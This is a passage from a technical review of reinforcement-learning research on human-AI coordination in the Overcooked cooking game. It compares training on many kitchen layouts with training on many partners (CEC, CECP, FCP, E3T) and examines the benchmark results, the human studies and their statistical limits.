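*On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) showed that a kitchen's layout can change how a team divides its work even when the robot's planning method stays fixed. The paper's system generates kitchens in the style of hand-made ones, repairs any that are unsolvable, and simulates a team delivering two soups in each. It keeps the best-performing kitchen it finds for each pattern of teamwork, such as "the robot carries all the onions" or "both carry the same number".

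When the onions, plates, pot and serving counter lined a narrow corridor, the best joint plan was for the chef inside the corridor to do everything. When both chefs could easily reach everything, they shared the work evenly or almost evenly. In other simulations, the robot had to guess what a simulated person was about to do. Both chefs stayed busy in kitchens with two accessible pots and two onion dispensers, while in long corridors one had to wait for the other to come out.

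Fontaine and colleagues then had 27 people play with the robot in 12 of these kitchens. In the kitchens chosen for uneven work, the human and robot differed more in how many onions they carried (p < 0.001) and how many soups they delivered (p = 0.01), but the difference for plates was not significantly larger. Both players were active at the same time for more of the task in the kitchens chosen for fluent teamwork (p < 0.001). The simulations had predicted differences in how long the players got stuck, but these did not appear, because people quickly gave way to the robot.

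The division of work also depended on the partner. The researchers made the simulated person act at random half the time and checked whether the kitchens still ranked in the same order by the robot's share of the work. For soups delivered, the rank correlation with the original order fell from 0.66 to 0.08. For onions carried, it fell only from 0.85 to 0.46, because in the most extreme kitchens one chef consistently blocked the other's way to the onions.

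A new kitchen can therefore give an agent a new role. An agent that always shared the work evenly in training may fail in a corridor kitchen because it has never had to wait while its partner does everything. This would count as a failure on the environment axis, even though the cause is the agent's inexperience with a different kind of teamwork.

### Controls that help to separate the causes

Testers can check whether unusual states explain an agent's low score with a new partner. Suppose an agent scores 200 with its usual partner and 60 with a stranger. The tester saves states from the games with the stranger, then has the agent and its usual partner play on from them. If they also score about 60, the states alone can explain the loss. If they score about 200, the cause is more likely to be how the stranger plays from those states. The episodes should be short, because the usual partner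 may soon bring the game back to a familiar state. The usual partner must also be able to handle the saved states, which a copy of the agent may not be able to do.

Using saved states to divide a cross-play loss into two parts is a proposal, but two existing studies come close to it. The state tests of Knott and colleagues start from unusual states, and *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which introduced CoMeDi, uses a similar idea in training. In its "mixed-play", an episode begins with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play moves. The agent then continues with a copy of itself and learns only from that second part. This is meant to stop agents from recognising a stranger by the state of the game and deliberately playing badly.

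**A tester could compare layouts with one workable convention to layouts with several.** The standard kitchens suit this poorly because they also differ in size, distances and difficulty. A better pair would be Coordination Ring and a copy with passing places, where the chefs could go either way without blocking each other. The tester would train separate agents in each kitchen and compare the gaps. If the gap were just as large in the kitchen with passing places, clashing directions could not be the main cause. This matched pair is also a proposal, but Wang and colleagues have already made a near equivalent for recipes, a second version of Forced Coordination with tomatoes added on a counter that both chefs can reach.

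Another proposal is to score partners on states matched for familiarity. The tester describes each state roughly, by the chefs' positions, what they hold, and what is on the counters and in the pots, then counts how often that description occurred in training. The agent plays short stretches with familiar and new partners, starting from states that were equally common in training. If a new partner still lowers the score, the cause is probably how that partner acts. Soups take too long to cook for such short stretches, so the score would have to count smaller steps, such as onions loaded.

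Matching is harder for agents with memory. An agent can reach a common state through unusual events, and if it remembers those events, its situation is still unfamiliar. The tester would have to match the preceding moves as well as the state, and few stretches of play with a new partner will have a close match in training.

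## Training on many environments, many partners, or both: the results

Researchers have tried to prevent failures on both axes by varying the partners agents train with, then the kitchens they train in, and most recently both.

### Four training objectives

The four main methods differ in who the agent trains with and where. In this table, m₀ is a single fixed layout, M is a large set of generated layouts, and J is the quantity the agent is trained to maximize. E is the average over the variables in its subscript.

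| Method | Training partners | Training layouts | Objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | Copies of itself | One | J(π) = S(π, π, m₀) |
| FCP | A pool P that trained in the same layout | One | J(π) = E_ρ [ S(π, ρ, m₀) ], with ρ from P |
| CEC | Copies of itself | Many | J(π) = E_m [ S(π, π, m) ], with m from M |
| CECP | A pool P_M that trained across many layouts | Many | J(π) = E_m,ρ [ S(π, ρ, m) ], with m from M and ρ from P_M |

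CEC is ordinary self-play averaged over layouts, with no partner pool and no bonus for varied behaviour. Its agents do need memory: in a small test game, Jha and colleagues found that agents with a recurrent network reached the maximum reward within 300 million steps, while agents without one never got above zero.

CECP's partners also have to train on many layouts. An FCP pool trained on one layout would be useless on the others, because its members can't cook there.

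Another method, Efficient End-to-End Training (E3T), has been CEC's strongest rival. Xue Yan and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It trains in one layout and needs no pool, because the partner is a copy of the agent that sometimes acts at random. As Kang and colleagues write it, the partner's policy is

ρ = (1 − ε)π + εr

where r picks actions at random and ε is the share of random actions. E3T also trains a network to predict the partner's next action, and feeds the prediction to the agent.

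### Dual Destination

Jha and colleagues first compared self-play, FCP and CEC in a game called Dual Destination. Two agents start on opposite sides of a small grid without walls. They earn 3 points for each step they stand on different green squares, and they lose 1 point every step. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both agents, so "red goes up, blue goes down" is as good as the reverse.

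The self-play and FCP agents trained on the fixed version. The CEC agents trained on a version that moves the agents and squares to random cells in every episode, but never into the fixed arrangement. All the agents then played with partners trained from other random seeds, in the fixed arrangement and in 100 new ones.

An oracle that responds perfectly to its partner takes three steps to reach its square in the fixed arrangement, losing 1 point in each. It then gains 2 points in each of the other 97 steps, for a total of 97 × 2 − 3 = 191, or 0.955 when normalised by dividing by 200. CEC scored 0.931 with a standard error of 0.013, which is within two standard errors of the oracle. A pair that takes k steps to get into place scores (200 − 3k)/200, so a score of 0.931 is equivalent to getting into place about a step and a half later than the oracle.

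Self-play agents failed with partners from other seeds even in the arrangement they had trained on. FCP agents did better in that arrangement but failed once the squares moved. CEC scored 0.966 in the 100 new arrangements, higher than the oracle's 0.955, presumably because random placement often puts the agents closer to the squares.

The methods ranked in the same order when the agents could see only the 3-by-3 block of cells around them. With new partners, CEC scored 0.74, FCP 0.61 and self-play 0.03.

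CEC did much worse in a version of the game with more ways to succeed. The agents could stand on the two green squares or on two pink ones, which gave them four good arrangements instead of two. In the layout where FCP and self-play had trained, CEC scored 0.404, FCP 0.251 and self-play 0.083. In new layouts, CEC scored 0.446 and the other two about 0.005. CEC lost more than half of its one-colour score in both tests, though Jha and colleagues describe the reduction as slight. The agents may have learned conflicting habits about which colour to use, or the game may have been harder to learn. Their scores when paired with copies of themselves would help to separate these explanations.

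### Five standard kitchens and 100 new ones

In Overcooked, Jha and colleagues trained separate self-play, FCP and E3T agents for each of the five standard kitchens, and CEC agents on generated kitchens. They used six seeds per method and trained every agent for 3 billion steps. They kept the five standard kitchens out of CEC's training, so when tested on them, CEC agents faced a new kitchen and a new partner, while the other agents faced only a new partner.

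CEC still had a higher average cross-play score across the five kitchens (130.5) than self-play, FCP and E3T. FCP and E3T scored zero in all 100 generated kitchens that no method had trained on, and CEC scored significantly higher there than every other method (p < 0.0001).

The five-kitchen result is stronger evidence than the zeros that varied layouts help with new partners, because the comparison put CEC at a disadvantage. The E3T and FCP agents could not cook at all in the kitchens where they scored zero, so those scores are little evidence of how they handle partners.

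Jha and colleagues suggest that agents trained in one kitchen learn sequences such as "move to the third cell from the left and interact" instead of the task. They illustrate this with maps of where agents went in Counter Circuit. One self-play agent always circled clockwise, with the chef at the top doing more of the work. Another circled anticlockwise, with the chef at the bottom doing more. These two agents played badly together, but a CEC agent could work with either. It moved around the whole kitchen and spent the most time near the pots, onions, plates and serving counter, while the self-play agents used at most one of the two pots.

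High cross-play scores between CEC agents trained with different seeds could still come from a habit that all CEC agents share. To check this, Jha and colleagues paired agents from different methods. They report that CEC agents worked with other methods' agents about as well as population-trained agents did. This is good evidence that CEC agents don't depend on a shared habit, but not that they work better with new partners than population-trained agents do.

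They then used the cross-method scores in a simulated population in which successful methods spread. If xᵢ is the share of the population that uses method i, fᵢ is that method's average score and f̄ is the average for everyone, the share changes at the rate

xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

The population moved towards CEC or its fine-tuned version, and Jha and colleagues take this as evidence that CEC agents generalise across methods. But the calculation can also favour a method whose agents play well only with each other, because once a method is common, its score depends mostly on those pairings. For example, if two methods each score 100 with their own kind and 20 with the other, whichever is more common at the start will take over, even though neither generalises across methods.

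### Specialising in one kitchen

Jha and colleagues also tested whether a CEC agent could become a specialist. They made five copies of each agent and gave each copy another 100 million steps of self-play in one standard kitchen, with a reduced learning rate. This added about 3 per cent to the agent's earlier training.

The fine-tuned agents had the highest cross-play scores in the standard kitchens, but they lost much of their general skill during the short period of specialised training. In the 100 new kitchens they averaged 41.7, well below the original CEC agents but above the agents trained in one kitchen from the start, which scored zero.

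The fine-tuning result resembles the trade-off in Capture the Flag, where McKee and colleagues found that agents trained on 100 levels beat agents trained on 10,000 on their own training levels but lost to them on other levels. The fine-tuning result is easier to interpret because it compares the same agents before and after specialising.

The extra training helped with new partners, which is a little surprising because self-play in one kitchen usually produces private conventions. The agents may have gained enough cooking skill to outweigh any clash of habits. They may also have started with similar habits, since they had all trained on the same range of kitchens.

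Someone who knows which kitchen an agent will work in can therefore fine-tune a copy for it and keep the original for others. Longer training might change the balance, since CEC's scores were still rising in all five kitchens after 3 billion steps.

### Early attempts to vary both

Varying the partner as well does not necessarily help. When Jha and colleagues combined CEC with E3T, using a partner that acted at random half the time, the average score in the five standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. In the 100 new kitchens, the combined agents scored 58.1, which was better than the fine-tuned agents but worse than plain CEC. Their reward during training was about half of CEC's.

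Jha and colleagues think the combination of noisy partners and changing kitchens required larger networks and longer training. Random actions also mostly make a partner a worse cook, and give the agent little practice with a competent partner who prefers a different route.

You, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, had more success with a different approach. They generated 6,000 small kitchens and built a pool of partners from frozen earlier versions of the agent. For each partner, the program stores the kitchens where the pair has scored lowest. It then selects the partner with the worst result in its store:

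next partner = the ρ with the lowest value of min_m S(π, ρ, m)

The agent trains more on the stored kitchens where it scores poorly, so it practises with difficult combinations of partner and kitchen instead of treating the two separately.

You et al. tested the agents in five unseen kitchens with a human proxy and with 20 people. Their method scored higher than three alternatives in every kitchen with the proxy, and in all but the hardest kitchen with people. One alternative used self-play in randomly chosen kitchens, which is essentially CEC's objective. Their method differed from this alternative in both the partners and the choice of kitchens, so we can't tell how much the partners contributed. They also acknowledge that earlier versions of one agent do not provide very different strategies.

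### How CECP works

Zhang and colleagues write that nobody had yet successfully combined partner and environment diversity, which overlooks the work of You and colleagues. CECP does use more independent partners and far more kitchens. Its training has two stages:

1. Train eight CEC agents from different seeds, each by self-play across generated kitchens.
2. Keep two of them for testing. Freeze early, middle and late versions of the other six, which gives a pool of 18 partners, and train a new agent with this pool across generated kitchens.

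The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game. Its network compresses what has happened so far into a set of numbers z, and a second part of the network uses z and the agent's own action a to predict the next state. The full objective is

J(π) − λL, where L = E[ −log p(sₜ₊₁ | z, aₜ) ]

L is large when the network gives a low probability to what happens next, and λ sets how much weight L gets. If a partner holding an onion stands at a pot, the agent can predict the pot's contents only by anticipating whether the partner will put the onion in. Zhang and colleagues included L because good predictions require the agent to represent both the kitchen and the partner.

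Training the six partners in the pool plus one new agent, at 3 billion steps each, takes 21 billion steps, seven times as many as training a single CEC agent. The pool can be reused to train several new agents, which lowers the average number of steps per agent. CEC agents were still improving at 3 billion steps, so some of CECP's advantage might disappear if CEC received the same total amount of training.

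### A complete two-by-two test

Zhang and colleagues compared four methods in Cooperative Foraging, a simple game based on tasks from neuroscience. Two agents move around a grid with two goals. They earn a reward only if both reach the same goal and stay there. Zhang and colleagues held out some goal locations and some partners, then tested every method in all four combinations:

| | Familiar partner | New partner |
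| --- | --- | --- |
| **Familiar goal locations** | All four methods do well | CEC's score drops |
| **New goal locations** | CEC and CECP do well, self-play and FCP fail | CECP does best, CEC gets about half of CECP's score, self-play and FCP fail |

Because CEC does well in new locations with a familiar partner, most of its trouble when both are new must come from the partner.

CEC agents could have this problem if they learned conventions that work on every map. For example, an agent that always heads for the upper goal will often choose a different goal from one that always heads for the left goal. Moving the goals during training doesn't discourage either habit.

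The result is narrower for CECP, because its held-out partners came from the same training procedure as its practice partners and differed only by seed. With two equally common conventions, the chance that a new partner uses one that none of six practice partners used is (1/2)⁶, or under 2 per cent. With ten, it is (9/10)⁶, or about 53 per cent. In a game with few conventions, a new partner will therefore usually use one that CECP encountered in training. Zhang and colleagues also held out only two partners.

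CECP and CEC differ in two respects, the partner pool and the prediction task. When Zhang and colleagues removed prediction from CECP in Overcooked, cross-play performance was clearly lower throughout training. This shows that prediction helps an agent with a varied pool, but how much the pool itself adds remains unknown, because a CEC agent might also gain from prediction. Training CEC with the same prediction task and comparing it with CECP would measure the pool's effect.

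### CECP in Overcooked

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, CECP had the highest average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens, although it had not trained there, and it also did best with human proxies in those kitchens. It scored higher than CEC in the 100 additional kitchens. Zhang and colleagues built each test proxy from only three to five recorded trials held out from training, so the proxies represent a small sample of human play.

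One might expect CECP to do well because its practice partners are unusually varied, but they aren't. Zhang and colleagues measured each pool with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

D = H(π̄) − (1/N) Σᵢ H(πᵢ)

where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a choice of action, πᵢ is one partner's policy and π̄ is the average policy of all N partners. D is zero if they all choose alike. Averaged over states in the five kitchens, it was 0.299 for CECP's pool, 0.309 for FCP's, 0.336 for MEP's and 0.429 for CoMeDi's. In Coordination Ring, CECP's pool was the least varied of the four.

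CECP's partners had never trained in these kitchens, so some of their variation may reflect uncertainty about what to do there rather than settled preferences. Either way, they varied no more within a kitchen than FCP's partners did. CECP's advantage seems more likely to come from training with moderately varied partners in many kitchens, together with the prediction task.

There is also some direct evidence that CECP agents respond to their partners. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the partner's stage of training from the agent's internal state z. Its predictions were better than chance and improved during the episode, while the same test found no such information in a CEC agent. In games with people, the players it labelled as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked, though the relationship was loose.

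The agents' actions also changed with the partner. In one state in Coordination Ring, the upper pot holds two onions, the right-hand pot holds one, and the agent is carrying another. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the nearer, right-hand pot and leaves the partner to add the last one. With a less skilled partner, it tends to go to the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. Across all five kitchens, the partner's stage affected the agent's choices in the same state more than chance would explain (p < 0.001).

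This is direct evidence that CECP adapts to its partner, but mostly to the partner's skill. Zhang and colleagues note that z captures a partner's broad skill level and not its particular intentions, so the analysis does not show how well CECP adapts to an equally skilled partner with a different convention.

### Are varied environments enough?

Jha and colleagues end an online summary of their work with "Environment diversity > Partner diversity". Zhang and colleagues conclude from the foraging game that varied environments alone do not stop agents from forming conventions. These claims are in tension, although the later paper builds on the earlier one and the two share two authors, Yancheng Liang and Natasha Jaques.

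No obvious difference between the games explains the results. Dual Destination rewards agents for choosing different squares, and the foraging game rewards them for choosing the same one. Both games have two good outcomes, and both require one agent to give way after the agents make incompatible choices. In the fixed version of Dual Destination, the map favors neither outcome, yet CEC agents from different seeds almost always coordinated on one. In the foraging game, similar agents lost about half of the available score.

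If one goal is much closer to both agents, they can agree on it without a convention, so CEC's losses may depend on how often the map has such a goal. A tester could divide the foraging episodes into those with an obviously faster goal and those without one. If conventions cause CEC's losses, the losses should be concentrated in the second group.

Results from the two-colour version of Dual Destination support Zhang and colleagues. This version has the same basic rules and training method as the original but more ways to succeed, and CEC's score with new partners fell by more than half.

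An independent comparison by Kang and colleagues suggests that CEC agents also form conventions in Overcooked. The table gives each method's scores with copies of itself and with agents from other seeds:

| Kitchen | Self-play agents | FCP | E3T | CEC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 121 / 38 | 82 / 52 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 181 / 98 | 203 / 175 |
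| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 234 / 165 | 221 / 219 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 176 / 105 | 112 / 81 |

CEC agents lost 37 per cent of their score in Counter Circuit when paired with agents trained from other seeds, 28 per cent in Forced Coordination and 14 per cent in Coordination Ring. Ordinary self-play agents lost much more, so training on varied kitchens clearly helped. FCP agents lost nothing and averaged 160 in cross-play over the four kitchens, compared with 132 for CEC and 102 for E3T.

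That order contradicts the results of Jha and colleagues, who found CEC ahead of both FCP and E3T on average. The studies used different settings. Kang and colleagues trained CEC for 3 billion steps but FCP and E3T for only 30 million, and they made E3T's partner random 30 per cent of the time instead of about half. They also list the five standard layouts as CEC's base environments, so it is unclear whether CEC had trained in the test kitchens. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how CEC handles new kitchens, but it does show that the ranking of CEC and FCP with new partners is not settled.

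An agent that has to cook in new kitchens needs to train in many kitchens, and no amount of partner variety in a single kitchen has replaced this. Training in many kitchens also removes habits that depend on particular positions, which improves play with unfamiliar partners. It is less reliable at removing habits that work in every kitchen. Training with varied partners seems to help with those, so the results don't support the general claim that environment diversity is better than partner diversity.

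### Playing with people

Both groups recruited people online to test their agents in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. Each person played several 200-step games in one kitchen, with a different agent each time and in random order.

| | CEC study | CECP study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 80 | 73 |
| Agents that had trained in the test kitchen | Self-play, FCP, E3T, fine-tuned CEC | FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE |
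| Agents new to the test kitchen | CEC, plus self-play and FCP agents from another kitchen | CEC, CECP |
| Highest score | E3T | CECP |

In Jha and colleagues' CEC study, CEC agents scored higher with people than self-play and FCP agents that had trained in the test kitchen, even though CEC had not trained there. The difference from FCP was significant (p < 0.001). Other self-play and FCP agents had trained in a different kitchen, so both the kitchen and the partners were new to them, as they were to CEC. These agents could not cooperate with people at all, and participants rated them the most frustrating partners.

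E3T scored higher than CEC. Its familiarity with the kitchen gave it an advantage but can't fully explain the gap, because the fine-tuned CEC agents had also trained there and still scored below E3T.

People nevertheless preferred the CEC agents. They answered seven questions after each game and rated CEC the most adaptable, most consistent and least frustrating partner. They also rated the fine-tuned agents significantly better than E3T (p < 0.01). Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC agents give way to people more readily, which lowers the score when the person has a poor plan.

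CEC agents had the fewest collisions with people, which fits this explanation. But an agent that does less work will also get in the way less. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem in their own human study by counting collisions per soup delivered. By that measure, their method, State-Blocked Coordination, did better than all the others, including CEC.

In Zhang and colleagues' CECP study, CECP scored significantly higher than every other method in both kitchens. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. This is strong evidence that CECP improves on CEC with human partners, since both agents were new to the kitchens and played with the same people.

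In the CECP study, Zhang and colleagues cite E3T but do not include it in any of their Overcooked comparisons. The omission matters because E3T was the one method that had beaten CEC with human partners in these two kitchens. CECP beat CEC in one study and E3T beat CEC in the other, but these results do not show how CECP would compare with E3T.

Other evidence about E3T is mixed. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports that E3T did better than every other method it tested except the paper's own, TALENTS. PACE, which Zhang and colleagues did include in their comparison, rewards an agent for identifying its partner. In the TALENTS paper's tests, it did no better than basic training with a partner pool. But in simulations by Kang and colleagues, E3T did much worse than FCP. E3T's performance evidently depends a lot on how researchers set it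 up, so only a direct comparison would settle whether CECP is better than E3T.

Tests in two kitchens are enough to show that people can work with CEC and CECP agents in a place the agents have never seen, but not how well the agents would do in new kitchens generally. Both kitchens are loops in which the players have to agree on a direction, so they test much the same problem.

More participants would not fix this. Suppose CECP led another method by exactly 20 points in one kitchen and 40 in the other. The average lead would be 30, but with only two kitchens sampled, the 95 per cent confidence interval for kitchens in general would run from about −97 to 157. Kang and colleagues had 40 people play in all five standard kitchens and found that the older methods did well only in certain kitchens.

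The CECP study could have compared the agents in 73 kitchens instead of two with the same number of games. Each of the 73 participants played with all six agents in one kitchen, so the study could have given each participant a different generated kitchen. The single-kitchen methods would probably have failed in nearly all of these kitchens, but the comparison between CEC and CECP would have provided much more evidence about performance in new environments.

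## How far the test layouts lie from the training layouts

A held-out kitchen may differ from the training kitchens only in where the pots stand, or it may have walls and passages unlike any in training. The size of this difference can greatly affect how well agents do. CEC agents did well in 100 kitchens that their designers had held out, but when another research group retrained CEC agents and tested them in a different set of held-out kitchens, the agents almost never delivered a soup.

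### Three kinds of new kitchen

The smallest change keeps the walls and moves the objects. Jha and colleagues tested CEC agents in kitchens changed this way. Their generator reuses the walls of the five standard kitchens, so every kitchen it can produce has one of five wall patterns, or at most ten if rotated versions count separately. The walls of the standard kitchens were therefore familiar to the agents, even though those kitchens were kept out of training.

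A tester can also mirror, rotate or narrow a layout. Mirroring and rotating move nearly everything but leave the job unchanged, so a chef can use the same strategy with the directions changed. Narrowing can change the job, because two chefs who could walk past each other before may now have to take turns.

The largest change usually comes from test kitchens that a person or a second program designed, which can have unfamiliar walls and distances.

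Checking whether a good strategy for one kitchen still works in another is a more useful measure of the distance between them than counting the cells that differ. Rotating a kitchen changes most of its cells without changing the task, while one extra piece of wall can close a passage and force the chefs to hand everything over a counter.

### How the Challenge trains its agents

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, built a benchmark around the largest of these changes. Agents train in generated kitchens that owe nothing to the five standard ones, then play in the standard ones. The generator places up to 15 pieces of wall, and one or two of each kind of station, on a grid 6 cells high and 9 wide. The researchers compared four ways of choosing the training kitchens:

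- **Random.** The program draws every position at random.
- **Replayed** (prioritised level replay, or PLR). Half the time, the program brings back a kitchen from a store of up to 4,000, favouring those where the agent seems to have the most room to improve.
- **Edited** (ACCEL). The program also replays stored kitchens, but makes 20 small changes to some of them, such as moving a pot or turning a piece of wall into floor.
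- **Learned teacher** (PAIRED). A separate policy, the teacher, learns to design kitchens by placing one object at a time. Two student policies train in each kitchen, and the teacher earns more when one does much better than the other.

The last three methods rely on regret, the difference between the best possible score in a kitchen and the agent's own score. Regret is zero in a kitchen the agent has mastered and in an impossible kitchen, where even a perfect player scores nothing, so choosing kitchens with high regret should avoid both. But nobody knows the best possible score in a newly generated kitchen, so each method has to estimate it. The learned teacher does this by comparing its two students.

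### Results in the five standard kitchens

Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained each agent for about 400 million steps and repeated every condition with five seeds. They tried three networks: a standard one with memory (CNN-LSTM), one that adds a layer of several specialised sub-networks (SoftMoE-LSTM), and one with a different kind of memory (CNN-S5). This table gives the average reward per episode when agents played with copies of themselves:

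| Training kitchens | CNN-LSTM | SoftMoE-LSTM | CNN-S5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 2.84 | 4.21 | 0.06 |
| Replayed | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Edited | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Learned teacher | 0.52 | 13.12 | 0.02 |
| The five test kitchens (oracle) | 204.44 | 216.76 | 166.63 |

Each delivery earns 20 points, so the best method's score of 13.12 amounts to about two soups every three episodes, while the oracle delivered nearly 11 soups per episode. An episode counted as solved if the pair delivered at least two soups. The best method solved 14.6 per cent of episodes and the oracle 99.7 per cent.

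The oracle needed half as many training steps, so the network can handle all five kitchens. The failure must come from the training kitchens or from what the agents learned in them.

The learned teacher's lead is less certain than the averages suggest. Ruhdorfer and colleagues report that it did significantly better than the other methods (p < 0.05). But their 95 per cent intervals are 13.12 ± 11.46 for the learned teacher and 4.21 ± 9.52 for random kitchens, so the difference is less than two standard errors if the runs are independent. The lead also depends on the network, since random kitchens did better than the teacher with the standard one.

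The teacher's students scored 33.4 in Asymmetric Advantages, where each chef can cook alone, but only 2.6 in Forced Coordination and 1.1 in Counter Circuit. The paper's main text says the agents had some success in Cramped Room and failed in the more complex layouts, but its appendix gives a higher score for Coordination Ring (28.8) than for Cramped Room (8.9). Those two rows may be swapped.

### Kitchens where no soup is possible

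About a quarter of the randomly generated training kitchens were unsolvable, because the generator doesn't check whether the chefs can reach what they need. Ruhdorfer and colleagues followed earlier work in leaving the training method to deal with these kitchens. They found that none of the four methods could guarantee solvable kitchens, even late in training, and many of the solvable ones required long, inefficient sequences of actions.

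Jha and colleagues had already pointed to the impossible kitchens as a weakness of the Challenge. An agent that trains for 400 million steps in random kitchens spends about 100 million of them in kitchens where it can't deliver anything. But replacing those kitchens would give it only a third more practice in solvable ones, which seems unlikely to close the gap between 4 and 217.

You et al. did check that their kitchens were solvable. Their generator fills a 7 by 5 grid at random, rejects duplicates, adds the two chefs, removes any station they can't reach, and keeps the kitchen only if a path-finding program confirms that it can be solved. Their method needs this check because it replays the kitchens where a pair has scored lowest. An impossible kitchen always scores zero, so without the check the method would keep prioritizing it. They say that even with the check, the method can select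 combinations of partner and kitchen that are too hard for the agent to learn from.

A solvability check can also be too strict. If it required that a single chef be able to reach every station, it would reject kitchens like Forced Coordination, where the chefs most need to cooperate.

You et al. built their 6,000 kitchens without using the standard ones, and their agents still outscored three alternatives when paired with a human proxy in five unseen kitchens. They took the test kitchens from an earlier study and chose them to range from easy ones, where the chefs can work in separate areas, to hard ones, where they have to avoid collisions. This result is more encouraging than the Challenge's, but the two are hard to compare. You et al. ranked methods against each other rather than against an oracle, and a proxy that already knows how to cook can earn points without much help.

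In both studies, replaying kitchens according to estimated regret was worse than picking them at random. In the Challenge, both the replayed and the edited kitchens gave worse results than random ones with the two LSTM networks. In the cross-play tests of You and colleagues, PLR did worse than random selection, and so did MAESTRO, which uses regret to choose partners and kitchens together. They found that MAESTRO's store filled with easier kitchens as training went on, although a curriculum is supposed to make them harder.

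### Mirrored, rotated and squeezed kitchens

The standard kitchens differ from the Challenge's training kitchens in many ways, so one can't tell from a low score there what went wrong. Ruhdorfer and colleagues therefore made a second test set with simpler differences. They started mainly from a plain square kitchen, varied the amount of floor space, and mirrored, rotated or squeezed the result. The number of these layouts is given as 32 in the paper's text and 28 in a figure caption. The 32 also include some randomly generated layouts, which might explain the difference.

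The table shows average rewards for agents with the SoftMoE-LSTM network, again playing with copies of themselves:

| Test kitchens | Random | Replayed | Edited | Learned teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | 18.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 16.2 |
| Medium | 13.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 31.5 |
| Small | 10.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 25.4 |
| Squeezed | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 4.7 |
| Squeezed and small | 10.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 8.4 |
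| All | 13.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 19.9 |

Within each row, the best strategy is the same apart from mirroring and rotation, so an agent that understood the task should score about the same in every version, but the scores varied widely. The learned teacher's overall average was 19.9, with an interval of ± 22.2. Ruhdorfer and colleagues conclude that the agents had not learned strategies that still work when a layout is mirrored or rotated.

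That reading is reasonable, but the interval alone can't establish it. A few successful training runs among several failures would also produce a wide interval, even if each trained agent played equally well in every orientation. Comparing one agent's scores in a kitchen and its mirror image would distinguish the two explanations.

The learned teacher's advantage also disappears in narrow kitchens. Its students did better than agents trained in random kitchens in the medium and small layouts, but worse in the large and squeezed ones. The students' score fell by 85 per cent between the medium and squeezed layouts, while the other agents' score barely changed.

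To see where the students failed, Ruhdorfer and colleagues drew heatmaps of how often the students visited each cell in their best and worst kitchens. The best average score in any kitchen was 84.4. The worst kitchens, where the students delivered few soups or none, tended to have narrow corridors or long distances between stations. The researchers attribute the failures to poor coordination and poor collision avoidance.

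A corridor or a long walk makes a kitchen harder for anyone, and there was no oracle for these layouts to measure how much harder. But distance can't explain a score of zero, which means the pair is failing to use the kitchen. Even if every trip between two stations took 10 steps, which is very long for a 6 by 9 grid, a chef working alone would need about 100 steps to load three onions, fetch a dish, serve the soup and walk back to the onions. That chef would still serve four soups, worth 80 points, in a standard episode of 400 steps.

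### New partners, but only in the standard kitchens

The Challenge also includes tests with unfamiliar partners. For each of the five standard kitchens, Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained 24 partners by the FCP recipe (eight seeds, with three levels of skill from each) and another 24 by MEP, which rewards variety. This table shows the average reward with the FCP partners. The first column is for a player that acts at random:

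| Kitchen | Random player | Learned teacher | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 7.4 | 45.7 | 126.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 20.5 | 24.0 | 59.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 8.9 | 11.7 | 22.6 |
| Cramped Room | 66.0 | 72.2 | 120.9 |
| Forced Coordination | 2.0 | 2.5 | 22.1 |
| Average | 21.0 | 31.2 | 70.3 |

The learned teacher's students scored more with these unfamiliar partners (31.2) than with copies of themselves (13.1), because the partners had trained in these kitchens and could cook there. Even a random player scored 66 in Cramped Room. Three-quarters of the students' total lead over the random player came from Asymmetric Advantages, so very little of it is evidence of cooperation. With MEP partners in Counter Circuit, the students scored slightly less than the random player.

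Training in five kitchens at once did not teach the oracle to work with unfamiliar partners. Its scores are more informative about partners because it already knew the kitchens. Its average fell from 216.8 with copies of itself to 70.3 with FCP partners. Some of that drop is due to the FCP partners being less skilled, but in Counter Circuit its score fell from 142 to 22.6, lower than most of its other results.

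The researchers also paired agents from different seeds. The learned teacher's students did poorly in Coordination Ring, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. In the simpler kitchens, they sometimes scored higher with partners from other seeds than with copies of themselves.

All of these partner tests used the five standard kitchens. The mirrored, rotated and squeezed kitchens appeared only in self-play, so the benchmark never combines a new partner with a controlled change of layout. In the tests with FCP and MEP partners, only the agent was new to the kitchen. Two partners who are new to both each other and the kitchen have a harder problem, because neither can rely on the other to know where things are.

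### Are CEC agents tied to five kitchens?

In a later version of their paper, Ruhdorfer and colleagues object that CEC trains on variations of the test kitchens and so solves a reduced version of the problem. To test this, they retrained CEC agents and ran them on the 32 layouts from their second test set. The average return was 0.46 ± 2.6, or about one soup every 43 episodes. They conclude that the agents had learned "brittle strategies tied to the five original Overcooked layouts".

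The objection is partly right, because CEC agents train inside the walls of the standard kitchens. All of the simulated Overcooked tests by Jha and colleagues used those same wall patterns, and the human studies used two of the standard kitchens, so none of these tests shows that CEC agents can cook in kitchens with other wall patterns.

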